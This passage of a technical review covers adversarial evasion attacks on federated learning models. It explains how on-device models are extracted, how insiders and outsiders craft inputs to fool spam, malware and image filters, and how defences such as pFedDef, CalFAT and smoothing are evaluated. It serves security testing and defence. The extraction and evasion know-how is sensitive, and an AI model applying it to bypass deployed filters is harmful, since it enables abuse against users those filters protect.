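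Extracting a model can still be hard when developers write their own encryption or use unusual software, according to *SoK*, a review of attacks on phone models (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The attacker also needs gradients, which most phone software cannot compute because it only makes predictions. Researchers have built tools that convert extracted models back into a form that allows gradients to be computed. Compression is a small obstacle. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, rebuilt a compressed image model from an Android service and saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model's behaviour and the original's.

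According to *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), developers typically put a single trained model into an app and give every user the same file. Both this paper and *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) conclude that knowledge from one compromised phone helps an attacker against all the others. The attacker is in the same position as an insider under FedAvg, but here that position results from how the developer distributes the app.

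### What encryption and protected hardware hide

Developers of federated systems use encryption and protected hardware mainly to keep users' data from the operator. Secure aggregation, for example, is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server average the clients' updates without seeing any single update. It does not hide the model that the server sends to clients, which is what an evasion attacker wants.

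Google's newer designs move more of the work into protected hardware on the server. *On-Device Personalization Federated Compute Server* describes phones training the model and a trusted execution environment on the server combining the results. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Gboard now uses a system in which phones upload encrypted data and protected hardware manages the keys. If training also moves into that hardware, phones no longer need to receive intermediate models, which removes the broadcast that Avent and colleagues worried about. However, a keyboard that predicts on the phone still needs the finished model there.

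The next table assumes that the app runs the whole model in the phone's ordinary memory, except in the last row.

| Protection | What it does | Can the phone's owner still get the finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Hides each client's update from the server | Yes |
| Protected hardware on the server | Hides uploads from the operator | Yes |
| Differential privacy | Limits what the model reveals about any one person | Yes |
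| Checks that a client is genuine | Keep fake or modified clients out of training | Yes, from the installed app |
| Partial broadcast | Sends each client only some of the parameters during training | Yes, if the phone later receives the whole model |
| Encrypted model file | Hides the model in storage | Often, because the app has to decrypt it |
| Protected hardware on the phone | Hides the parameters while the model runs | Only by breaking the protection |

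Partial broadcast, in which each client downloads only some of the model's parameters, appears in Google's *differential privacy semantics for odp*. It would weaken an attacker who relies on copies of the model received as a client during training. If each download contained a random tenth of the parameters, the attacker would need about 22 downloads to collect 90% of them, and the collected parameters would come from different rounds.

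Protected hardware on the phone is the only protection in the table that directly addresses this attacker. However, protected environments can't easily reach the phone's graphics processor, and Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with on-device models used it. A model as small as Gboard's might run well enough without the graphics processor. Android also has an isolated area called the Private Compute Core, which hosts features such as automatic captions. According to *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), it restricts what servers and other apps can learn about the user, which is a different aim from hiding a model from the phone's owner.

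Reading the model is usually even easier in a federation of organisations than in a phone app. A hospital that runs the training software on its own servers has the model's parameters in their memory. Lyu and colleagues also describe business participants as more technically capable than consumers. An insider with white-box access is therefore a realistic attacker for a federation of banks or hospitals, and for a phone app unless its developer has taken unusual care to protect the model.

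### Who supplies the input

Gboard's next-word prediction, the best-known application of federated learning, is a poor target for evasion attacks because the person typing supplies the input. Even with a perfect copy of the model, an attacker could change a suggestion only by changing what the victim types.

In their review, Huang and colleagues write that reading the model in a phone app is often practical, but they call control of another user's input a "strong and less practical assumption". One of their examples is an app that checks photographs of skin for cancer. Patients take the pictures themselves, so a stranger who wants to cause a wrong diagnosis would first have to get into the phone or alter the app.

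The assumption is weak when the attacker supplies the input. A spammer writes the email that the filter reads, and a malware writer supplies the program that the scanner checks. Similarly, Google Messages uses a service called SafetyCore to detect nudity in images and blur them, and the sender chooses the image. Guyomard and colleagues extracted SafetyCore's model and used PGD to alter images so that the service misjudged them.

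Guyomard and colleagues' attack on SafetyCore shows that evasion can work against a model deployed on phones. They tested it on their own phone and don't present SafetyCore as a federated system. A federated image filter deployed in the same way would still have the same weakness, because federated training doesn't change who sends the picture.

A tester can determine how much control the attacker has over the input before running any attack. If the attacker and the victim are the same person, such as someone trying to fool a face check on their own phone, the attacker has full control. If the victim creates the input alone, evasion requires a second compromise, and the tester should explain how the attacker achieves it.

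### Changes that leave the input working

Sending the input is only half of the problem for data other than images. An image with slightly different pixels is still an image, so PGD can change its values almost freely. Most other models work on features that a program calculates from a real object. If $z$ is the object and $g(z)$ its features, the attacker has to solve

$$\max_{z' \in Z(z)} L\big(w,\, g(z'),\, y\big)$$

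where $Z(z)$ contains the altered versions that still do the attacker's job. Running PGD directly on the features ignores this restriction, and may return a list of numbers that no real object could produce.

Suppose a network monitor uses the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. An attacker needs to send 5,000 bytes and would normally use 10 packets averaging 500 bytes. If each feature can change by up to 10%, PGD might produce 9 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 450. This is impossible, because 5,000 bytes in 9 packets average 556. To lower the average, the attacker has to use more packets. Eleven packets average about 455 bytes, which is within the limit, but this raises the packet count, whereas PGD lowered it. The effects of the two changes may partly cancel out, so the real attack may fail even though the attack on the features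 succeeded.

An attacker can change many features of a program in only one direction. Sun and colleagues extracted a malware detector with more than a thousand features, including the system functions that an app calls and the permissions it requests. A malware author can add a harmless permission or a function call that never runs, but malware that steals text messages can't drop the permission to read them. If an attack needs ten changes and six are removals of this kind, the malware author can make only the other four or must find a different way to write the program.

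Guyomard and colleagues note that for emails, where no small steps exist between words, an attacker can often alter the text's numerical representation and then look for words that match it. That last step can undo the attack, because the closest available word may be far from the point PGD found or may change the meaning.

Radio signals are continuous, but an attacker doesn't control how they change on the way to the receiver. If the receiver uses a model to identify the type of signal, the attacker can transmit a small extra signal to confuse it. The path through the air shifts the phase of this extra signal by an angle $\varphi$, which, to a first approximation, multiplies its effect on the loss by $\cos\varphi$. At 60 degrees half the effect remains, at 90 degrees none does, and beyond 90 degrees the extra signal helps the model. Experiments that add the extra signal to recorded data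 at the receiver omit this phase shift. Researchers also need to check that the intended recipient can still decode the message.

Even image attacks face a mild version of this problem. A messaging app may compress a picture, and software usually resizes it before it reaches the model. An attacker who knows these steps can account for them when computing the alteration, but a test that feeds altered pixels straight into the model skips them.

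### Which federated results pass this test

Several federated experiments outside image recognition altered numbers that an attacker could not set freely. The next table sorts these experiments by what the attacker would have to do in practice.

| Experiment | What the attack changed | Could an attacker deliver it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news, Kim and colleagues | Numbers representing an article | Not shown; someone would have to write a matching article |
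| Film ratings, Kim and colleagues | A user's ratings | Perhaps, after rounding to ratings that the site accepts |
| Electricity use, the 2025 comparison of federated and central detectors | Consumption data | Perhaps, by someone who controls the meter, if the readings stay plausible |
| Bankruptcies and advertising, Qiu and colleagues | A party's own embedding | Yes, the party sends these numbers itself |
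| Film reviews and credit records, Yao and colleagues | Embeddings in transit | Yes, if the attacker can alter the messages |

The vertical attacks are the most realistic of these attacks. The server sees only the embedding, so the attacker doesn't need a review or a bank customer that matches the altered one. The published accuracies for the first three experiments are better read as a limit on what the model can withstand than as a forecast of what a forger or a dishonest customer would achieve.

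A tester can measure how many attacks on the features also work against the complete system. For each successful attack, the tester tries to build a working object, runs it through the system and counts a success only if the model is still wrong. If 900 of 1,000 attacks succeed on the features, 300 of those lead to a working object and 200 of the 300 still fool the model, the success rate is 20% instead of 90%. The system may still be vulnerable in the other 80% of cases, because an attacker who searches among working objects from the start will usually do better than one who repairs the output of PGD.

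### Datasets that were not made for federations

The image results have a different weakness. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, point out that most datasets used in federated learning research were not designed for it, so researchers have to divide them among invented clients. This is true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which provide much of the evidence on transfer between clients. The choice of split affects the results because how far an attack transfers depends partly on how different the clients are.

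Some datasets come with natural clients. FEMNIST contains about 805,000 handwritten characters grouped by writer, and Sentiment140 contains 1.6 million tweets grouped by user. FEMNIST clients differ in their handwriting, how much they wrote and which characters they have. Splitting CIFAR-10 by class reproduces only the difference in which classes each client has. An attack crafted on one writer's personalised model might transfer less well to another's than the CIFAR-10 results suggest, or better, since all writers share the same alphabet. Running the attacks of Kim and colleagues on FEMNIST would be an easy way to find out.

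### Language models with public starting weights

Outsiders already have the starting weights of a federation that fine-tunes a public language model, such as one of the two versions of Google's Gemma 4 intended for phones. To save computation, clients often leave the public parameters unchanged and train only a small correction to each layer:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here $W_0$ is a public matrix, and the clients train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With a width of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 32,768, or 0.8% as many. An outsider who has never joined the federation therefore knows almost all the numbers in the finished layer.

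This doesn't make the outsider's attack 99% as effective as a white-box attack, because even a small correction from fine-tuning can change the model's behavior a lot. The attack's success depends on how similar the two models' gradients are on the inputs under attack. The outsider also lacks any new output layer, such as one that sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and has to train a substitute on their own examples.

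Experiments on ordinary phone apps suggest that attackers benefit considerably when a model is fine-tuned from a public one. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker identifies the public model behind an app and builds a similar model to craft adversarial inputs. It succeeded against 38 of 53 real Android apps with fine-tuned models (72%). The apps weren't federated, and the attacker could examine each app's model to identify the public one. If a federation announces which model it fine-tunes, the attacker can skip that step.

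Public weights can also weaken the protections that hide fine-tuned weights. Large models are too slow to run entirely in protected hardware, so some designs keep a small part there and run the rest on the ordinary processor with disguised weights. An attack called ArrowMatch, also in the review by Huang and colleagues, compares the directions of the disguised weights with those of the public model. Fine-tuning usually changes these directions very little, so the attacker can match the disguised weights to their public counterparts and recover the private weights.

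These results concern access to the model and provide little evidence about how well altered text transfers between the clients of a federation. Huang and colleagues list training and generative models on the phone among the directions for future research. A direct test would give three attackers the same messages and number of word changes. One would have only the public model, one would also have a correction from halfway through training, and one would have the final correction. If the attacker with only the public model does as well as the one with the final correction, restricting who may join the federation won't reduce the threat.

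Gboard's language models are a partial exception. Zhang and colleagues trained some of them on a public collection of web text before federated training began. An outsider can download the same text and train a model on it, but the result would be a surrogate, not an exact copy of the starting weights.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have demonstrated the parts of an inference-time attack on a live federated system, but in separate studies. Suliman and Leith extracted a federated model from a widely used app. Their later experiments used a public collection of text messages and updates that they generated themselves, so no real user was attacked. Guyomard and colleagues fooled a deployed model on their own phone. Kim, Li, Xiong and their colleagues measured how attacks transfer to a federated model or between its clients, but all the clients were simulated. None of these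 studies reports a real-world incident.

The research literature is also a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues screened 2,002 papers for their survey of federated learning security and kept 217. They group attacks on the model mainly under poisoning and malicious or fake clients. The survey's selection reflects what researchers publish and cite, which may differ a good deal from what criminals do.

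A real attack could easily go unnoticed. A spam message that someone crafted using a copy of the filter looks to its recipient like any other spam that got through. Even an operator who has the message can't easily tell whether the sender used the filter's parameters or just tried different wordings until one worked. Evidence that the sender used the parameters would have to come from elsewhere, such as an extracted model on a seized computer or for sale online.

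## Choosing and testing a defence

Because an operator is unlikely to notice these attacks, the model itself has to withstand them. The usual defence is adversarial training, which is harder in a federation than in one place. Researchers have proposed many improvements, but they tested some only against attackers who may not have known about the defence.

### Adversarial training in a federated round

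Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters whose loss stays low after an attacker has done the most damage that the budget allows:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network, so the trainer runs PGD on each example and treats the result as the worst case. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed examples with their correct labels. The two steps alternate because every change to the parameters changes which perturbations do the most harm. If the PGD used in training is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

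Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, moved this procedure into federated learning. In each round, a client does the following:

1. It receives the current model from the server.
2. For each batch of $N$ examples, it runs PGD on its own copy of the model to alter $K$ of them.
3. It updates the parameters using the $K$ altered examples and the $N-K$ unaltered ones.
4. It sends its parameters to the server, which averages them as in FedAvg.

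The server's work doesn't change, and no altered image leaves the client. Zizzo and colleagues tested the method with 51 clients, which held equal shares of the data and all took part in every round. Half of each batch was adversarial. Each cell below gives accuracy without the attack, then under PGD.

| Dataset | Central adversarial training | Federated adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.2%, 92.8% | 99.1%, 90.9% |
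| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.3%, 80.4% | 88.7%, 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.2%, 38.6% | 70.3%, 35.6% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is a useful reference point. Li and colleagues got a similar result, 39%, with a larger federated network under the same max-norm budget of 8/255. A much higher figure for that dataset and budget needs an explanation.

### The cost of crafting attacks during training

One PGD step takes about as much computation as one training step on the same example. With ten attack steps, an adversarial example therefore takes 11 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and a batch that is half adversarial takes six times as much as an ordinary batch. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, put the usual computation for adversarial training at three to ten times that of standard training. A data centre can handle the extra computation, but an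 old phone may not finish its round in time.

The remedy that needs the least computation is to use one attack step instead of ten. *SAFE* (2026), a federated method for devices that read brain signals, trains with the one-step attack FGSM to reduce the load on clients with little computing power. But one-step training can leave a model much less robust. In the centralised experiments of *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, a network trained on FGSM examples had 27% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for one trained on PGD examples. Both networks were attacked with FGSM, which should have favoured the one trained on it.

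A moderate reduction seems safer. Kim and colleagues found that robustness hardly improved beyond 30% adversarial training data or five PGD steps. By the same rough count, those settings require 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, instead of six times. Clients can reduce computation further by reusing each set of adversarial examples for several rounds, although the examples gradually become outdated as the model changes.

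*A Survey on Foundation Models for Personalized Federated Intelligence* (2025) calls full adversarial training of large pre-trained models computationally prohibitive and points to methods that train only a small part of the model. In *Lorica*, Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) freeze the public weights and train thin correction matrices on adversarial examples. The clients share these corrections, and each keeps its own final classification layer. For a medium-sized image model, a client trains about 1 million parameters instead of 85 million.

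Qi and colleagues measured the time saved with a larger model on a computer designed for vehicles. The time to upload an update fell from 48 seconds to 0.9, but the time for one pass over the training data fell only from 2,410 seconds to 1,380. The client has fewer parameters to update and send, but PGD still has to run through the whole network at every step.

Two other methods also leave most of the model unchanged. *FedAPT* (2025) trains short prompts for models that link images with text, and outperformed five baselines under 100-step PGD on eleven datasets. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026) replaces PGD with a small network that generates perturbations, and compares one shared generator with a separate one for each client. The generators alter a text's numerical representation, so testing such a defence also requires real messages.

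### Training on uneven data

The results in the first table come from data that every client had in equal proportions. Zizzo and colleagues also tried 3,500 clients on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer. Training failed to converge when half or all of each batch was adversarial. It worked when the clients used 10% adversarial examples for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the remaining 2,300.

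The resulting model had 72% accuracy without an attack and 34% under PGD, compared with 83% and zero without adversarial training. Attacks with 100 steps and 40 random restarts lowered the accuracy of all the adversarially trained FEMNIST models by a further 10% to 20%. If these are percentage points, the federated model's accuracy under the stronger attack was about 14% to 24%. An operator who couldn't experiment with the clients' data beforehand might also have trouble finding a schedule that works.

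Adversarial training can increase the differences between clients, a problem that *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) addresses. Each client crafts perturbations against its own local copy of the model, so clients with different data also train against different attacks. In the most extreme case, where each client has only one class, *Studying Various Activation Functions* reports that a ten-class model trained this way had 11% accuracy even without an attack, which is close to guessing.

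Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, change the loss to compensate for uneven classes. Let $f(x)$ be the model's list of scores for input $x$, and let $\pi_k$ list the share of each class in client $k$'s data, plus a small constant so that no share is zero. The client minimises

$$-\log\, \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(f(x) + \log \pi_k\big)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and the subscript $y$ picks out the correct class. Suppose a client has 900 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and the model gives a dog photograph equal scores for both classes. The ordinary loss treats this as a probability of 50% for "dog". The calibrated loss treats it as 10%, so the client has to raise the dog score by a further 2.2 to reach 50%. The client's local preference for cats ends up in the correction term instead of the shared parameters. When the model makes predictions, it leaves out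 the correction.

The next table compares CalFAT with plain federated adversarial training and with the half-adversarial batches that Zizzo and colleagues used. The dataset is CIFAR-10 with uneven classes.

| Method | Without attack | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples adversarial | 47.0% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| Adversarial and ordinary examples | 53.4% | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| CalFAT | 64.7% | 31.1% | 22.9% |

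CalFAT greatly improves ordinary accuracy, but its gain in robustness depends on the attack. Robustness rises by more than four points under PGD but only 0.4 under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. CalFAT is therefore a good way to recover ordinary accuracy, but the evidence that it makes models harder to fool is weak. It also assumes that a given class looks the same at every client.

Sharing some data is a less targeted remedy. In the one-class experiment, giving clients images from a common pool of 500 per class raised accuracy from 11% to 67% when there was no attack, and from 11% to 54% under one of the attacks. The results for clients with two classes are less reliable, because the paper gives their accuracy without sharing as 27% in one place and 58% in another. A federation whose members can't share data would need public or synthetic examples for the pool.

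### Clients that cannot afford adversarial training

If only some clients can run PGD, the others send updates from ordinary training, which make the averaged model less robust. Hong and colleagues try to pass robustness on to these other clients through batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean from the values inside a network and divides the result by their standard deviation. Adversarial images shift these means even when the change to the image is invisible.

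Their method, FedRBN, therefore keeps two sets of averages and standard deviations, one for ordinary images and one for adversarial images. A client that can't run PGD has no adversarial set, so the server estimates one from the clients that can, giving more weight to those whose ordinary statistics resemble that client's. The client then freezes the estimated values and trains the rest of its network on ordinary images passed through both sets, which takes about twice the computation of standard training.

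The researchers tested this on digit images from five sources, divided among 50 clients. Accuracy under attack was 62% when all the clients ran PGD and 56% when only a fifth of them did, using about 40% of the total computation. In a further test with stronger attacks, FedRBN had 48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 33% for FedAvg with adversarial training, so the advantage doesn't depend on a weak attack. On larger, more varied images, accuracy under attack fell from 36% to 28% when only a fifth of the clients ran PGD.

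FedRBN is designed for clients whose images look different from one another's, and it may not help when clients hold different classes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, with classes spread unevenly across clients, it had 21.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below plain federated adversarial training.

### Insiders, outsiders and pFedDef

Under FedAvg, every client has the victim's exact parameters, even after adversarial training. Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters and tested pFedDef, which adds adversarial training to FedEM's personalised mixes of shared networks. They used the same budget in training and in the attack.

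| Dataset | Defence | Without attack | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| CelebA | Federated adversarial training | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 78% | 35% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | Federated adversarial training | 37% | 7% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | pFedDef | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Fake News | Federated adversarial training | 61% | 0% | 61% |
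| Fake News | pFedDef | 79% | 52% | 53% |

On CIFAR-10, a model trained with federated adversarial training gets 70% of the images wrong when an insider attacks it. An operator who tested the model only against outsiders would conclude that this defence nearly solves the problem.

Kim and colleagues summarise pFedDef's advantage as a 60% increase in robustness against insiders. This is the relative increase in accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, from 0.30 to 0.48. The absolute gain is 18 percentage points, and the model still misclassifies more than half of these images. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues repeat the 60% in their survey without the two accuracies, so a reader could easily mistake it for the share of attacks that the defence stops.

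The gain on CIFAR-10 also costs 14 points of ordinary accuracy. If a share $q$ of the images comes from an inside attacker and the rest are ordinary, pFedDef classifies more images correctly only when

$$0.66(1-q) + 0.48q > 0.80(1-q) + 0.30q$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 44%. An operator who expects few attacks would need a strong reason to choose pFedDef, such as a very high cost for each successful attack. The choice is easier on CelebA, where pFedDef has the same ordinary accuracy and nearly twice the accuracy against insiders, although it does worse against outsiders.

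#### How pFedDef divides the work

The operator sets a target share $G$ of adversarial training data, which was one half in the main experiments. Each client $c$ reports the largest share it can afford, $R_c$. The algorithm then chooses each client's actual share, $F_c$:

1. Each client starts at $G$, or at $R_c$ if it can't afford $G$.
2. The algorithm picks a random client with computing power to spare and raises its share in small steps.
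3. It stops when the client reaches its limit or when a further step would no longer reduce the imbalance below, then moves on to another client.

$$\sum_{m}\Big|\sum_c F_c\, n_c\, \pi_{c,m} - G\sum_c n_c\,\pi_{c,m}\Big|$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of examples at client $c$, and $\pi_{c,m}$ is the weight of network $m$ in that client's mix. (The printed formula leaves one client index undefined, so this version follows the stated aim.) The imbalance measures how far each shared network is from receiving its proper amount of adversarial data.

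Suppose two clients have 1,000 images each and share two networks, and the target is for half of the data for each network to be adversarial. The first client can't run PGD, and its mix gives the networks weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The second can make up to 90% of its data adversarial, and its weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The networks should therefore receive 800 and 200 adversarial images. If the second client makes half its data adversarial, it provides 350 and 150, so the imbalance, which is the sum of the two gaps, is 500. If it makes 90% adversarial, it provides 630 and 270, and the imbalance falls to 240.

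Every few rounds, each client uses its current personalised model to replace the adversarial examples in its training data. Training otherwise follows FedEM. Kim and colleagues found that redistributing the work helped most when few clients had the resources to run PGD.

#### Attackers that the tests leave out

Kim and colleagues don't say whether the outsider's surrogate had adversarial training. If it had none, 77% is too optimistic, because a better outsider would adapt to the defence by training the surrogate adversarially too. In the central experiments by Mądry and colleagues, attacks crafted on a separately trained copy of the defended network lowered its accuracy by 23 points, compared with three points in the test by Kim and colleagues. The experiments differ in their budgets and networks, but the gap is large enough to justify repeating the test.

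The insider's result against pFedDef may also be too optimistic. An insider who holds all the shared networks could optimise one perturbation for many possible mixes at once:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} L\Big(\sum_m \pi^{(j)}_m h_m,\; x+\delta,\; y\Big)$$

where each $\pi^{(j)}$ is a randomly drawn set of weights. pFedDef resisted the colluding clients in Kim and colleagues' tests well, and they conclude that it also resists attackers who try other weights. But those clients averaged separate changes, which is usually weaker than optimising one change for all the mixes together, so the 48% is best treated as an upper limit until someone runs the stronger attack.

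Local tuning raised the robustness of adversarially trained FedAvg models against insiders to about the level of pFedDef. Local tuning would be a much simpler defence, but it still needs testing against an attacker who has kept the last shared model.

### A learned mask on singular values

Xiong and colleagues add a filter in front of each client's model. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes each colour channel of an image as a sum of simple patterns:

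$$x = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i m_i\, \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each pattern $u_i v_i^\top$ has a strength $\sigma_i$, which the mask multiplies by a learned number $m_i$. The mask is meant to weaken patterns that attackers exploit and keep those that carry the content. Xiong and colleagues define the mask as a grid the size of the image, but only its diagonal has any effect, so the mask for a 32-by-32 channel has just 32 values that matter.

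Each client trains its mask and model together, weighting ordinary and adversarial loss equally and adding FedProx's penalty for drifting from the global model. The server averages the models but not the masks. The next table gives the changes, in percentage points, from adding the mask to federated adversarial training, with the range covering four gradient-based attacks.

| Dataset and network | Client data | Change without attack | Gain under attack |
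|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | IID | −0.9 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | IID | +0.4 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Non-IID | −2.6 | 4.6 to 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Non-IID | +3.0 | 8.4 to 9.3 |
| SVHN, VGG11 | IID | 0.0 | 2.5 to 7.4 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | IID | −0.2 | 1.6 to 3.5 |
| SVHN, VGG11 | Non-IID | +0.5 | 1.1 to 3.4 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | Non-IID | +1.3 | 1.4 to 3.1 |

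The mask improved accuracy under attack in every setting, by one or two points in some and nine in others. In the setting with the largest gain, ordinary accuracy also rose by three points, so the mask may have made training on uneven data easier as well as making the model more robust.

The main doubt is about the attacker, because Xiong and colleagues craft the inputs on the attacker's local surrogate but don't say whether it includes a mask or even adversarial training. They also report no attack on the complete defended model using its own parameters.

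Accuracies this high suggest that the surrogate lacked the defence. With IID data, VGG11 with adversarial training alone kept 84% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an iterative attack similar to PGD, and adding the mask raised this to 85%. White-box tests of federated adversarial training with the same budget gave 36% and 39%. Clients in an IID federation have very similar models after a single pass of local training, so an insider attacking with its own defended model should have reduced accuracy to much nearer the white-box results.

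A tester can settle this with three surrogates: one without the defence, the attacker's own defended model with its mask, and the victim's complete model. If accuracy falls sharply with the second or third surrogate, the mask was mainly protecting against attackers who didn't know about it. Gradients through the decomposition can become extremely large when two patterns have nearly equal strength. The attacker can avoid this by holding the patterns $u_i$ and $v_i$ fixed when computing the gradient and recalculating them after every step.

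### Certified smoothing and secret keys

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class gets at least a share $p$ of the votes (more than half), no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in $\ell_2$ length can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a 0-to-1 scale and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.32.

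The guarantee is useful for a shared model because it holds even against an insider who has all the parameters. *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) combines smoothing with federated adversarial training. Clients need to train on noisy examples because a model that can't classify noisy images has no stable majority to certify. In a personalised federation, each client's model needs its own certificates.

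The radius is small compared with many of the attacks in federated experiments. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote guarantees a radius of only about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. If Kim and colleagues' budget of 4.5 uses the 0-to-1 scale, covering it would take noise with a standard deviation of about 1.2, which is more than the full range from black to white. Running a network 100,000 times for one prediction is unrealistic on a phone, although an operator could certify a sample of test images in a data centre.

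A certificate guarantees only that the prediction won't change, so a wrong prediction can be certified too. A tester should therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the perturbation budget.

Another defence relies on a secret key. In *Revamping Federated Learning Security from a Defender's Perspective*, Kumar, Mitra and Mohan (2024) use the key to scramble the pixels of each image, then train a model on the scrambled images to give predictions similar to an ordinary model's. This can hinder an outsider who builds a surrogate model from normal images, but it provides no certified guarantee of robustness.

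Scrambling an image's pixels with a key doesn't stop an insider if the clients share the key. Scrambling moves each pixel without changing its value, so it doesn't change the size of a perturbation. An insider can run PGD on the scrambled image and then move the pixels back to their original places. A test of this defence should include an attacker who has the key.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

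PGD can fail because a model is robust or because its gradients are useless. Zizzo and colleagues produced an extreme example of the second case on MNIST by simulating malicious clients in a federation that used Krum, the rule that picks a single update in each round. This is an attack on the training, but the resulting model shows how misleading a standard test can be.

The malicious clients divided their model's scores by 100 during training and removed the division afterwards. The scores became so large that the model gave almost all the probability to one answer for every image, and its loss was nearly flat around each image. When a gradient is small enough, the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

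Under ordinary PGD, the global model appeared to have 82% accuracy. Attacks crafted on another model lowered its accuracy to 13%. When the researchers scaled the scores back down before computing the gradient, accuracy fell to 0.3%. This was still an attack on the same classifier, because scaling all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which one is highest.

The next table lists several published results with similar warning signs. A faulty test can produce these signs, so a tester should investigate them before drawing a conclusion about the defence.

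| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under attack than without it | An attacker can always leave the input unchanged | 77% under PGD and 66% without an attack, *Studying Various Activation Functions*, ten clients |
| One attack step does more damage than many | More steps should find a change at least as harmful | 54% under FGSM and 58% under PGD, Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
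| An attacker who knows less does better | The better-informed attacker could use the same method | 53% with only the public weights and 58% under white-box PGD, Qi and colleagues |
| Accuracy drops a lot under other attacks | PGD may have stopped too early or in the wrong place | 31% under PGD and 23% under AutoAttack, CalFAT |
| Accuracy stays well above zero at a huge budget | The attacker could turn every image grey | Needs a test at several budgets |

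The defence in the first example adds random noise to test images before they are classified. Noise added after the attack can disrupt the attacker's carefully crafted change. This may not explain the whole result, since noise shouldn't make an attacked image easier to classify than an untouched one. An attacker who knows about the noise would average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

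Qi and colleagues' results contain a similar anomaly. On CIFAR-100, one baseline had 12% accuracy without an attack and 25% under PGD. In the main CIFAR-10 test, attacks did lower the accuracy of their own method, but a one-step attack oddly did more damage than PGD. Different attack budgets could explain this. The reported gains in robustness are uncertain until someone repeats the tests with equal budgets and AutoAttack, but this doesn't affect the savings in memory and communication.

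The gap for CalFAT is less worrying. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The plain method lost four points and CalFAT lost eight, which suggests that PGD overstated CalFAT's advantage over the plain method, but a model with 23% accuracy under AutoAttack has some real robustness.

Some defences hide the gradient on purpose. Pelta, for example, keeps part of the gradient calculation inside protected hardware. Nguyen and colleagues note in their review that Pelta has nearly perfect accuracy under one attack, but that its evaluation doesn't report accuracy without an attack. An attacker can respond by querying the model or using a surrogate, so a test should include both.

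### A test procedure

The tester first measures the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs for each client, with and without the defence. An average can hide clients for which the defence has made the model nearly useless. On FEMNIST, Zizzo and colleagues found that clients with higher accuracy on unaltered inputs also tended to have higher accuracy under attack, so the same clients may do badly on both measures.

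Next, the tester attacks the complete defended system, including any mask, noise or scrambling. If a component blocks the gradient, the tester can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient but keep the real component when making predictions. If a component is random, the tester averages over many runs. If the defence produces extremely confident predictions, the tester scales down the scores or uses the difference between the two highest scores as the loss.

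A defence for a horizontal federation, in which clients hold whole models, needs to be tested against at least the attackers in the table. For a vertical system, the tests need to use attacks on the embeddings instead.

| Attacker | Model used to craft the inputs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Insider or anyone who extracts the final model | The victim's complete defended model | PGD with at least 100 steps and several restarts; AutoAttack |
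| Insider in a personalised federation | Its own model, the last shared model, and many possible mixes | The same attacks, optimised across all the available models |
| Former client | Its most recent copy, with the defence | PGD |
| Outsider with data | A surrogate trained with the same defence | PGD and the skip attack or another transfer attack |
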